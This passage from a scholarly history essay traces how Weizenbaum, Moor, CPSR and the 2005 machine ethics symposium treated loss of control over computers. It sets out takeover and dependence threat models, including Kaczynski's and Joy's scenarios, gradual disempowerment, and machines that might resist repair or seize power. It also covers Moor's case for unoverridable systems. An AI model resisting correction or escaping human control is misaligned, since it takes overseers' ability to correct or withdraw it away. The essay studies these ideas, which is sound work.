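Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks people should never give to a computer, however well it performs them. This goes further than asking for programs that people can understand.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he quotes his own statement that he sees "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. He argued from the difference between a computer's experience of the world and ours, not from the weakness of computers. A human being grows up in a body, among other people, and a machine does not, so he concluded that its intelligence must always be alien to ours in certain human affairs.

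The Social Science Research Council's short guide to *Computer Power and Human Reason* presents this as a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can eventually get a machine to do. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things that nobody can put into numbers. On this view, a computer that sentences a defendant has calculated a result without choosing it, even if a good judge would have passed the same sentence.

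Weizenbaum was happy to let an automatic pilot keep an aeroplane on course. He objected to a system that would interview patients at a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, although he thought it technically feasible. He wrote that there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as decisions he would have kept from computers, partly because nobody can tell why a large AI program reached a particular result.

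He had two further tests for research, which Downes quotes. Scientists should give up work that a civilised person ought to be disgusted even to contemplate, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. They should also give up work that will plainly have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", such as automatic speech recognition. He pointed out that the Defense Department, the main sponsor of speech recognition research, saw it as a big step toward an automated battlefield, and he believed that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls.

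The test of disgust has no obvious bearing on loss of control. The test of irreversible side effects bears on it directly, because a scientist following it would stop before anyone had shown that harm was likely, provided that the harm could not be undone. Later writers who wanted to slow or halt work on superintelligence reasoned in much the same way. But almost every important technology, including the printing press, has irreversible effects that nobody fully foresees. A rule that forbids speech recognition, now an ordinary feature of telephones, will also forbid many other technologies.

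Another of Weizenbaum's military stories, in which no machine escapes anyone's control, shows where his main interest lay. According to another set of slides from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described scientists who wanted to end the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. Weizenbaum was troubled that intelligent people had lost confidence in moral reasons that they could not express as engineering, and he called this the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

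### The quarrel with McCarthy

The book's best-known critic was John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", he called it moralistic and incoherent. He was alarmed by the idea that scientists should not do research that might lead to an "obscene" picture of humanity, because officials could interpret such a vague word however they liked. In a March draft, McCarthy (1976) also complained that Weizenbaum makes extreme statements and later contradicts them, which makes it hard to tell what he believes.

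Weizenbaum's response lists five main points that McCarthy's draft attributed to the book: (1) computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, (2) there are tasks computers should not do, (3) science has led people to a wrong view of life, (4) science is not the main source of knowledge, and (5) certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum accepted the second, argued in favour of the fourth, and rejected or corrected the other three. He explained that the fear of machine psychotherapy was that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. He said the book's main point, so far as it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics.

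McCarthy's five points do not include programs that nobody understands, and Weizenbaum, who objected to much of the review, did not object to that omission. In his rejoinder, *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy conceded that he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge without qualification. He also proposed a public debate at MIT on whether science had become a slow-acting poison, whether computers could ever understand humans, whether research could be obscene, whether compulsive programmers existed, and whether a certain approach to natural language was reasonable science. None of these questions concerned people's ability to correct the systems they depend on.

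The exchange did not narrow their disagreement. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his review, so Weizenbaum's published answer still applied.

Benjamin Kuipers, a young researcher at MIT, was more sympathetic. He thanked McCarthy for the review but enclosed his own notes on the book's good points, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He thought harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers obscured the book's "important concerns". Sarasin (2022) still found the book's argument sweeping, contradictory and backward-looking.

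This quarrel shows how hindsight can distort a reading of the book. The author and his fiercest critic both took it to be mainly about science and human dignity. Readers looking for AI risk today will go straight to the ninth chapter, but its argument about control is only one part of the book. A computer ethicist who read the whole book in 1976 could easily have drawn a different lesson.

### Three ways to lose control

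Good's 1965 paper, which Section 1 introduced for its argument about an intelligence explosion, differs from the work of both Wiener and Weizenbaum and is much more cheerful than its reputation suggests. Good began by saying that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*, and he spent most of the paper on how to do it. The danger appears mainly in his proviso that the machine be docile. He argued at length that such a machine was possible, but on the scale used here he did little more than mention that it might get out of control.

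| | What goes wrong | How capable the machine has to be | Why people cannot put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | The machine pursues a goal as stated, and people wanted something else | Better or faster than people at one task | They find out too late |
| Weizenbaum | Institutions obey a program whose rules nobody knows | No better than the administrative software of the 1970s | They cannot change or remove the program without wrecking the institution |
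| Good | The machine designs ever better machines and may not be docile | Better than any person at every intellectual task | They may need the machine itself to tell them how to control it |

The argument for worrying about AI takeover that became standard after 2000 combines Good's idea of a machine more intelligent than people with Wiener's idea of a machine that pursues its goals literally. It draws almost nothing from Weizenbaum, which is a little surprising because he held two of the beliefs it depends on: that there is no known limit to how intelligent a computer could become, and that its intelligence would be alien to ours. He concluded from these that computers should not treat patients or judge defendants, but he did not ask what such a machine might do to people who tried to switch it off.

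### Whether dependence is catastrophic

Weizenbaum did not address catastrophic AI risk if the term covers only takeover. But two recent accounts describe existential catastrophes that happen gradually, and he might have addressed risks of that kind.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the standard example is an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption. Each harm may be survivable, but together they weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

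Weizenbaum describes well how institutions weaken. He saw many institutions at once becoming unable to change their own rules, which makes an institution less able to cope with a shock. But he does not say how a failure in one institution would spread to others, and he describes neither a triggering shock nor a final collapse. His account therefore contains one premise of Kasirzadeh's argument but not its conclusion.

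*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity might permanently lose its influence without a collapse and without any AI having planned it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People exert some deliberate control over these systems, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, so they cannot entirely neglect people's interests. If AI takes over those roles, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people will find it harder to control them deliberately. Each system can also weaken people's control over the others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the state.

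Weizenbaum covers the first reason, since neither officials nor voters can effectively demand different rules when nobody knows a system's current ones. He has nothing comparable on the second. The institutions in his book still need their staff, and the officers and managers who obey the computer could refuse with some courage. The Pentagon of 1970 could not have fought a war without soldiers. The situation he describes is therefore easier to recover from than the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues, at least until machines can do nearly everything that people do. He does match them on irreversibility, since his "irreversible commitment" comes close to the stricter official definition of loss of control.

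Weizenbaum seems to have argued that institutions can lose control by depending on computers, and to have suggested that a whole society could too. He did more than mention this risk, which many researchers now take seriously, but he did not argue that it threatened humanity's survival or long-term future. His work shows that people in the ethics of computing had discussed losing control before 2014, though he did not discuss losing control to a superintelligence.

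### From a book to a field

Some later work could raise this to the next grade, *research*. Ronni Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, took up the subject of his ninth chapter. Rosenberg drew on literature about computers and society to define what makes a system incomprehensible, and argued that incomprehensibility is strongly related to the necessity of trusting the system. This turns a complaint about managers into something closer to a theory. If nobody can check a system, people must either trust it or do without it, so trusting it is no longer a personal weakness.

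Weizenbaum's chapter builds on Wiener's article, and Rosenberg's thesis builds on Weizenbaum's chapter. But these are only three texts in twenty years, Weizenbaum supervised the thesis himself, and the thesis was in electrical engineering and computer science. Together they are better described as the start of a research programme than as a programme.

Nobody took responsibility on behalf of a field, and Weizenbaum would probably not have wanted a field to take it. He had remarked that people with a firm sense of their own identity need not ask how to act. McCarthy found something menacing in this, because it seemed to call for a priesthood to apply it. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite. People were constantly asking experts what to do, and he did not believe they needed "expert" guidance on moral questions. He wanted each scientist to judge his own work and, if necessary, refuse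 to do it. Computer ethics was just then becoming a subject with its own teachers, and Moor would give it an influential definition nine years later. Weizenbaum, its most famous early author, had warned about control, but he had also given the field a reason to doubt that such questions should belong to specialists.

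## What computer ethics did with the question after James Moor defined the field

Weizenbaum did not want specialists to settle moral questions for other people, but Moor thought that some questions about computers needed specialist work, because people often could not answer them until someone had clarified them. In his 1985 article *What Is Computer Ethics?*, he defined computer ethics as the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology, and the formulation and justification of policies for using it ethically. Most computer ethicists came to regard the article as a foundation of their field. Brey (2000) called it "by now classical" and agreed with Moor about the field's central aim. Whether computer ethicists carried Wiener's and Weizenbaum's warnings forward therefore depends partly on whether this definition covered them.

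### Policies for new powers

A typical problem in computer ethics, according to Moor, begins with a policy vacuum. Computers let people do something new, and either nobody has a policy for it or the existing policies seem inadequate. Often a conceptual muddle lies behind the vacuum. A company that wants to protect its programs may think it only needs a rule about intellectual property, but the right rule depends on what a program is. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright is the natural protection. If it is a process, a patent is, and if it is more like an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. Stealing office computers raises no such problem, because people already know that burglary is wrong.

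Moor expected policy vacuums to keep appearing because computers are logically malleable, meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. He thought computers would first do existing jobs and then change what those jobs were. For example, in the American presidential election of 1984, television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. This changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is.

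Logical malleability sets no upper limit on the capabilities of the machines that computer ethics could study. If people could describe intelligent thought in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations, as AI researchers hoped, a machine that thinks better than people would create a very large policy vacuum. Moor did not draw this conclusion. His forecasts concerned elections, work, money and education, and he mentioned neither Wiener nor Weizenbaum.

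Moor came closer to catastrophic AI risk when he discussed how what happens inside a computer is hidden from view. One danger is invisible abuse, as when a programmer made a bank's computer pay him the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest. Another is invisible programming values, which are choices that programmers build into a program and its users cannot see. American Airlines' reservation service, SABRE, sometimes suggested one of the company's own flights even if it was not the best available. Sometimes the programmers do not notice the choice either. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never produced several independent faults at once, as happened in the accident.

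Moor thought invisible complex calculation was perhaps the most disturbing kind of invisibility. In 1976, mathematicians at the University of Illinois used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. A person could check any given part of the calculation but not all of it. So a person may understand a program without understanding the calculations it performs. Moor then raised a case with far more at stake, the use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The computers can be wrong, and there may be no time to confirm what they report, but people who decided without them might make worse mistakes. Moor asked what the policy should be and left the question open.

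Moor's concern goes beyond Weizenbaum's, because his calculations would be too large for anyone to inspect even if the program were short and tidy. The programs Weizenbaum described had become incomprehensible through years of patching, which better management might have prevented. But Moor asked only whether people should believe the computer's answer, while Weizenbaum had also asked whether they could still get rid of the computer once they stopped believing it.

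Moor's definition thus admits loss of control as a topic without requiring anyone to study it. But he also wrote that computer ethics had to formulate policies for living with invisibility, and that "we must decide when to trust computers and when not to trust them". This comes close to the kind of statement that would refute the claim that no field had accepted the question. A critic could cite it against computer ethicists who ignored the risk of a war started by a computer's mistake, or of dependence on systems that nobody can check. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because Moor was writing about machines that make errors, not machines that resist correction. His definition also covers only policies for *using* computers. Brey wanted to add their development and management, which matters because a laboratory could lose control of a machine before anyone had put it to use.

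### Delegating decisions to competent machines

Six years earlier, Moor had written more directly about handing control to computers in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). His main example was Samuel's checkers program, which Wiener had used to show that a maker could lose complete control of a machine. Moor used it to show that computers make decisions in the full sense, since the program examines the possible moves, evaluates them and picks one. He thought people who denied this would underestimate what computers might do to society. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control", he wrote, and the issue for him was which parts of our lives, if any, computers should control.

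Moor answered that people should first find out what a computer is good at, as they would with a human expert. They can look at its record and the reasons it gives. For a decision with a clear standard of success, such as which horse to bet on, the record is usually enough. A professor's grades are harder to classify as correct or incorrect, so the reasons matter more. Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thought understanding a program's inner workings was useful but not essential in principle, because people judge each other's competence without looking inside each other's heads.

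This put Moor at odds with Weizenbaum, who held that computers are always outsiders to human affairs, so even their correct decisions must rest on bases that no human being should accept. Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent. A computer that never has an infection may still work out how to treat one, and a computer judge might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He argued only that Weizenbaum had no grounds for calling this impossible, not that it would happen.

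Moor was right about that, but he didn't answer Weizenbaum's argument about institutions. A program can pass a test of competence and then grow, like the ones Weizenbaum described, until nobody can test it properly.

Moor also considered three general rules for limiting computers and rejected them all. The first was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. He thought this too strict, since a computer that diagnosed illnesses far better than doctors could save many lives. He also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people make better, because sparing people dull or dangerous work may be worth some loss of quality.

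The remaining rule was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor called it the most reasonable of the three, especially given all the stories about computers taking control and enslaving people. But he argued that if computers drove cars much more safely than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive moral case for not letting people override them.

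Here a founder of computer ethics considered a loss of control and concluded that people might sometimes do well to choose it. That clearly counts as *argue* on the four-grade scale. However, the example supports less than it appears to, because Moor did not distinguish between overriding a single decision and withdrawing the whole system. A passenger who cannot grab the wheel has lost control of the journey, but a government can still ban the cars. The dangers of dependence and takeover concern whether people can withdraw the whole system. Moor also said that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why they should prefer it to a human being, but they would gain little by asking if they could no longer act on the answer.

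Moor did accept one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Otherwise a computer might, for instance, promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare. That outcome is close to what Yudkowsky later wanted Friendly AI to prevent, but Moor treated the prohibition as a rule that people could simply impose, and did not discuss how to make a machine follow it. The rule also would not have helped Wiener's factory owner, because his machinery never changed its goal.

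Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that nobody could follow the rule, because values are too intertwined with computer decision making for people to keep the choice of values to themselves. Moor's later example of airline reservations supports her, because any program that lists flights has to put some of them first.

### Nuclear war by computer error

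Nuclear war was the catastrophe that computer professionals worked on most seriously in the 1980s. Computer scientists at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began discussing it in 1981 and incorporated Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1983. At first the group dealt only with the use of computers in warfare, concentrating on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme that funded research on AI and advanced computers.

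A computer fault had already set off a nuclear alert, which Borning (1987) describes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then more. About a hundred bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers became suspicious because the displays followed no logical pattern and different command posts were receiving different information. They called off the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The system constantly tested its communications lines by sending messages in the same form as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and a single faulty chip had begun replacing the zeros with random digits.

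Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who did this work with CPSR, thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had had enough time to judge the evidence for themselves. He worried more about a false alarm during a crisis, when officers would be readier to believe it and each side's preparations could alarm the other. He also worried about launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. This policy removes most of the time people would have to notice a mistake.

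Borning thought better components would not solve the problem, because the most harmful errors occur when people specify what a system should do, which requires them to foresee every circumstance in which it might operate. In October 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. The difficulty of foreseeing every circumstance is a version of Wiener's problem with stated goals.

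AI played a small part in Borning's argument. He said that computer systems, including the AI systems of the day, lack common sense and typically give no sign that they have exceeded their limits. He thus treated AI as one more kind of unreliable software. But he introduced the subject by asking how dependent society should be on computer systems and computer decision making, and he considered nuclear weapons the most compelling case of that general question.

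AI was more central for Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, Thompson (1985) took up Moor's question about competence and answered that no test could ever establish the competence of some systems. Nobody can try out a launch-on-warning system under realistic conditions, and simulation does not fill the gap, because its designers include only what they already think relevant. If they forgot the moon when they specified the system, they will probably forget it when they test it too. We can trust a thermostat to act alone because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters to its decision. For more complicated tasks, somebody can always ask "But what if...?", and Thompson thought only a system with general intelligence could deal with whatever came up.

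He also thought people would need a reliable way to tell whether a machine had general intelligence, but that almost by definition, no test can reliably measure the ability to cope with the unexpected. The only test he would trust was for the machine to pass as human in ordinary life. Until a machine did so, people would have to stay involved, and he warned that just pushing a button when a light comes on does not count as supervision.

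Moor could have accepted much of this, because by his own standard nobody is justified in relying on a machine whose competence cannot be demonstrated. But he wrote as though gathering the evidence were mostly a matter of effort, and Thompson identified a class of systems for which it could not be done. A superintelligence would probably belong to that class, since nobody could safely test whether it would seize power when it had the chance. Thompson did not make this point. He was concerned with whether very intelligent machines would have the moral sensibility of, say, a good judge.

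### The dispute over Star Wars

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", raised the same problem on a larger scale. It was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, which would have required the largest software project anyone had attempted. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on military aircraft, resigned from the project's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which the ACM reprinted in its main magazine.

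Parnas began with the difference between software and most other engineering products. A small change in the load on a bridge produces a small change in how far it bends, so an engineer can test it at some loads and predict how it will behave at others. Software has an enormous number of possible states and no such continuity. A program may work in a thousand cases and fail in the next, even if the best programmers wrote it. Large programs become reliable because people use them, find the errors and repair them. A missile defence could not go through this process. Nobody could test it in a real battle beforehand or know what the enemy's weapons and decoys would look like, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct the program.

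One of the eight essays is about AI, which some people hoped would solve the problem. Parnas thought AI was dangerous because people might believe in it. He was scathing about expert systems, programs that try to reproduce human experts' rules of thumb. The rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, the programmers keep adding new ones to handle the cases that fail, and eventually nobody can predict what the program will do. MYCIN, which Moor had used to illustrate how people could check a computer's competence, was a program of this general type. Parnas also pointed out that missile defence might have no experts to copy, since it was doubtful that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

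McCarthy, Weizenbaum's old opponent, took the other side. In a letter, McCarthy (1985) wrote that the opponents of missile defence had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". He was right on a narrow point, because Parnas's argument shows only that nobody could be confident the system would work, and it might still have worked. But a country deciding whether to rely on a defence against nuclear weapons needs that confidence. McCarthy also argued that simulated battles can be more complex and stressful than a real attack. Thompson's objection applies here, since even a very demanding simulation can leave out the one thing its designers overlooked.

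The argument reached a fairly wide public. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects pieces from 1985 to 1987, including an article in *The Atlantic* that explained the software problem and AI to general readers. An August 1985 issue of the RISKS Forum, an online digest that Neumann (1985) edited, carried contributions on missile defence by Parnas and McCarthy, and an item headed "Can a Computer Declare War?". The same question came up in a lawsuit that Borning describes. The plaintiff argued that the United States was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that this was unlawful because it left the president no time to decide.

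On large accidents, this work reaches the grade of *research*, because people worked on the problem for years, answered each other and added to a shared stock of cases and arguments. CPSR also came close to taking responsibility for the problem on the profession's behalf. It saw itself as continuing the older warnings, and in 1987 it established a Norbert Wiener Award, which went first to Parnas and the next year to Weizenbaum.

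However, most of the people who did this work were computer scientists rather than the philosophers who were building computer ethics as an academic subject. They also worried about computers that weren't capable enough for their jobs and might, for example, mistake the moon for an attack, whereas writers on takeover worry about machines that are too capable. Some of the advice would apply to both problems, particularly Parnas's advice not to rely on a system that nobody can test before it has to work. But an engineer could have followed the whole debate of the 1980s without meeting the idea that a machine might understand its situation well and still act against people.

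### What students of computer ethics read

Collections made for teaching give some idea of what became of the question in the academic field. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) describes the contents of *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*, an anthology that Deborah Johnson and John Snapper edited in the year of Moor's definition. It has five parts:

- codes of conduct for computer professionals
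- responsibility, with most of the articles about legal liability
- privacy and security
- computers and power
- software as property

The anthology includes an excerpt from *Computer Power and Human Reason* in the part on power, and Moor's 1979 article at the end of the part on responsibility. So the first generation of students could read both Weizenbaum and Moor on what people should leave to computers. The arrangement probably encouraged them to ask who would be to blame for a computer's decision, or who would gain power from it, rather than whether people could take the decision back.

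The question also appears in later reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* still asks which decisions computers should not be allowed to make, and whether handing decisions to them weakens people's ability to understand and fulfil their own responsibilities. This is a version of Weizenbaum's worry, but it concerns moral responsibility more than survival. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), Johnson included "more heinous weapon systems" and the secret monitoring of individuals among the things that computers make possible, referring to what people might do with computers.

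By the middle of the 2000s, the field had also adopted Wiener as a founding figure. A later anthology, *Computer Ethics*, reprints his 1960 article in an opening part on the field's history and nature, together with Parker's rules of 1968, two of Weizenbaum's essays and Moor's definition. Students could therefore find a warning about uncontrollable machines among the founding texts of their subject. That does not show their teachers treated it as an open problem, since an editor may reprint a text for historical interest alone.

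These collections are good evidence that their editors considered privacy, property, liability and professional conduct central to the field, which is also how Bynum and Müller describe it. The collections are poor evidence that catastrophic risk was never discussed, because a textbook may cover Bill Joy's essay or human extinction in a few pages that its table of contents doesn't mention. Showing that none did would require searching every edition. The collections do support the conclusion that writers continued to discuss what to delegate to computers, usually as a question about responsibility.

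CPSR moved in a similar direction, taking up a wide range of issues besides war and helping to start the Electronic Privacy Information Center. It dissolved in 2013, the year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Moor himself moved on to machine ethics. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006), he distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he explained again in two later articles. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) describes the four kinds as follows:

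- *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. So are the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and a warning device tells a pilot that the ground is near.
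- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor described them as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it.
- *Full ethical agents* can also make and often justify ethical judgements, and have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult human beings are the standard example.

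Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought implicit agents were too modest a goal, because increasingly independent robots would have to handle situations their designers had not planned for. Full agents might never exist. Explicit agents were sophisticated enough to be philosophically interesting and practically useful, and people could assess them by examining the reasons they gave, the method he had proposed in 1979. He suggested that one might distribute aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where he thought the human relief effort had been incompetent. Building such a machine would also force philosophers to make their theories precise. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) added a more urgent reason, the growing use of drones and battle robots around civilians.

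Moor said little about machines beyond this level. He called the question of whether robots could become full ethical agents "a wonderfully speculative topic", but he did not expect it to happen in the foreseeable future, if at all. He thought that goal was too high, "at least for now". He was arguing for a research goal that people had some chance of reaching, not claiming that more advanced machines would be safe.

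The scheme also makes it easy to overlook superintelligence. Moor sorted machines by how they handle ethical considerations and whether they have minds like ours, not by how much they can do. A superintelligence without consciousness would not be a full ethical agent, however powerful it was. If it pursued a badly chosen goal and had no ethical principles, it would be an ethical impact agent, in the same class as the watch.

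Moor noticed that good principles can cause problems when a machine follows them literally. A robot that obeyed Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids it to let a human come to harm, might leave its owner and roam the world protecting strangers. It might also obstruct its owner's plans, because almost any plan involves some risk. Moor concluded that Asimov's laws were inadequate as a system of ethics, but he did not ask whether the owner could stop the robot.

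Critics objected that nobody could hold a robot responsible, since it makes little sense to punish one. Moor replied that robots without full agency would have no rights, so people could simply repair them if they malfunctioned. His reply assumes that people would still be able to make the repair, which is reasonable for a robot that distributes aid. But a machine capable of takeover might prevent it. Moor did not discuss that possibility in his 2007 or 2009 article, although he later co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on the subject.

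## How the 2005 AAAI symposium treated human extinction

Moor presented an early version of his paper on machine ethics at the AAAI symposium in November 2005. The participants were deciding what machine ethics would cover, so their programme is a good place to check whether the field overlooked catastrophe from the start.

The organisers included Michael Anderson, who taught computer science at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, who taught philosophy at the University of Connecticut. An old encyclopedia entry, *Machine ethics*, quotes the organisers' statement of purpose for the symposium. They observed that earlier research had left all the ethical reasoning to people, and they thought the time had come for "adding an ethical dimension to at least some machines".

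### Nineteen papers

The proceedings contain a preface and nineteen papers, which AAAI (2005) lists by title. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How to put ethics into a machine, and which ethics to choose | 10 | "Deontological Machine Ethics" |
| The moral or legal standing of machines and their place among people | 5 | "The Ambiguous Ethical Status of Autonomous Robots" |
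| What machine ethics is and whether it makes sense | 3 | "The Nature and Importance of Machine Ethics" |
| Whether robots threaten humanity's future | 1 | "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us" |

Titles are only a rough guide, and any of these papers could mention extinction in passing, but the titles clearly suggest that it was not a main concern. Even the one paper with "safety" in its title is about household robots. In it, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki distrusted rules written by a few ethicists and suggested that a robot should search the web to find out how most people judge an action.

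Some participants did consider more advanced machines. Moor and the philosopher Steve Torrance both considered what would follow if robots of human-level ability eventually arrived. Susan Anderson's *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* used the example of Andrew, the robot hero of Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey their orders, and allow it to protect itself only if this conflicts with neither duty. When bullies order Andrew to take himself apart, he can't refuse or fight back. Someone rescues him and explains that people have an irrational fear of intelligent robots. Anderson compared this fear to the irrational beliefs that led white Americans to mistreat black Americans.

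She concluded that it would be immoral to impose the Three Laws on a robot like Andrew, because they would enslave a being with moral standing. She also hoped that such robots might teach people to behave better. But the fear in the story is irrational because Asimov made Andrew harmless, so the story offers little guidance on whether to fear a real machine whose principles nobody has verified. The law of obedience also lets people stop a robot, so anyone who drops it needs another way to stop one with the wrong principles.

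### Bill Joy's warning

The exception in the table is the paper by Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. He used his keynote lecture at the symposium to answer the best-known recent warning that machines might cause human extinction.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published the warning in *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end the human species. He had become uneasy in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive soon. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a passage that Joy found especially troubling. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally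 insane but saw some merit in this part of his reasoning.

Kaczynski asked readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make. The machines would then be in effective control, even though people had not deliberately handed over power and the machines had not seized it. People would depend on the machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he thought it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed everyone else's work.

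This is the dependence that Weizenbaum described, but on the scale of a whole civilisation and with a better explanation of why people would allow it. Weizenbaum's institutions became stuck with computers that might decide no better than people had, whereas Kaczynski's machines do decide better, so each step towards dependence is sensible when people take it. Every step would also pass Moor's 1979 test of whether a computer has shown itself competent.

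Joy added two other dangers. He took one from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, which more efficient mammals from the north displaced within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output, but he expected robots to eventually succeed humanity.

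The other danger was self-replication, which Joy considered the main difference between these technologies and earlier weapons. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many", he wrote. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to build something that copied itself. This argument works better for an engineered virus than for a robot, which needs factories. Joy said it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a species of robots that copies itself, but he did not explain how robots would become able to do this.

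He based his timing on hardware, expecting that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec imagined. He admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. But after a career of trying to make software reliable, he thought people overestimate their ability to design things, and he doubted such a future would turn out as well as its enthusiasts hoped.

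Joy rejected technical shields against these dangers because he thought the shields would be at least as dangerous. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He knew that technologies companies were developing for profit would be harder to inspect, and he wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of conduct and blow the whistle on violations.

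Some people told Joy that experts had already written about all this and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it all day. He replied that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting". So by 2000 people already disagreed about whether anyone was responsible for the question. By Joy's account, those who said yes pointed to bioethicists, although computer ethics was by then an established field with its own journal.

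### Bringsjord's keynote

In a version of his lecture published in 2008, Bringsjord argued that Joy's reasoning, at least the part about AI and robotics, did not show that the future would be dark, though he did not promise a safe one. He also called Kaczynski's argument fallacious. He thought people should fear what some humans might do with robots, not the robots themselves.

Part of Bringsjord's case concerned free will. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes his demonstration with PERI, a robot in his laboratory that held a ball representing the Earth. PERI could hold or drop the ball, but the people who programmed and controlled it had made the choice. In a more elaborate version, PERI did whatever a theorem-proving program showed to be advisable, but people had written that program too. A random element would make the robot surprising but not free. The philosopher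 John Sullins objected that upbringing and culture "program" people similarly, so Bringsjord's argument would show that people are not moral agents either.

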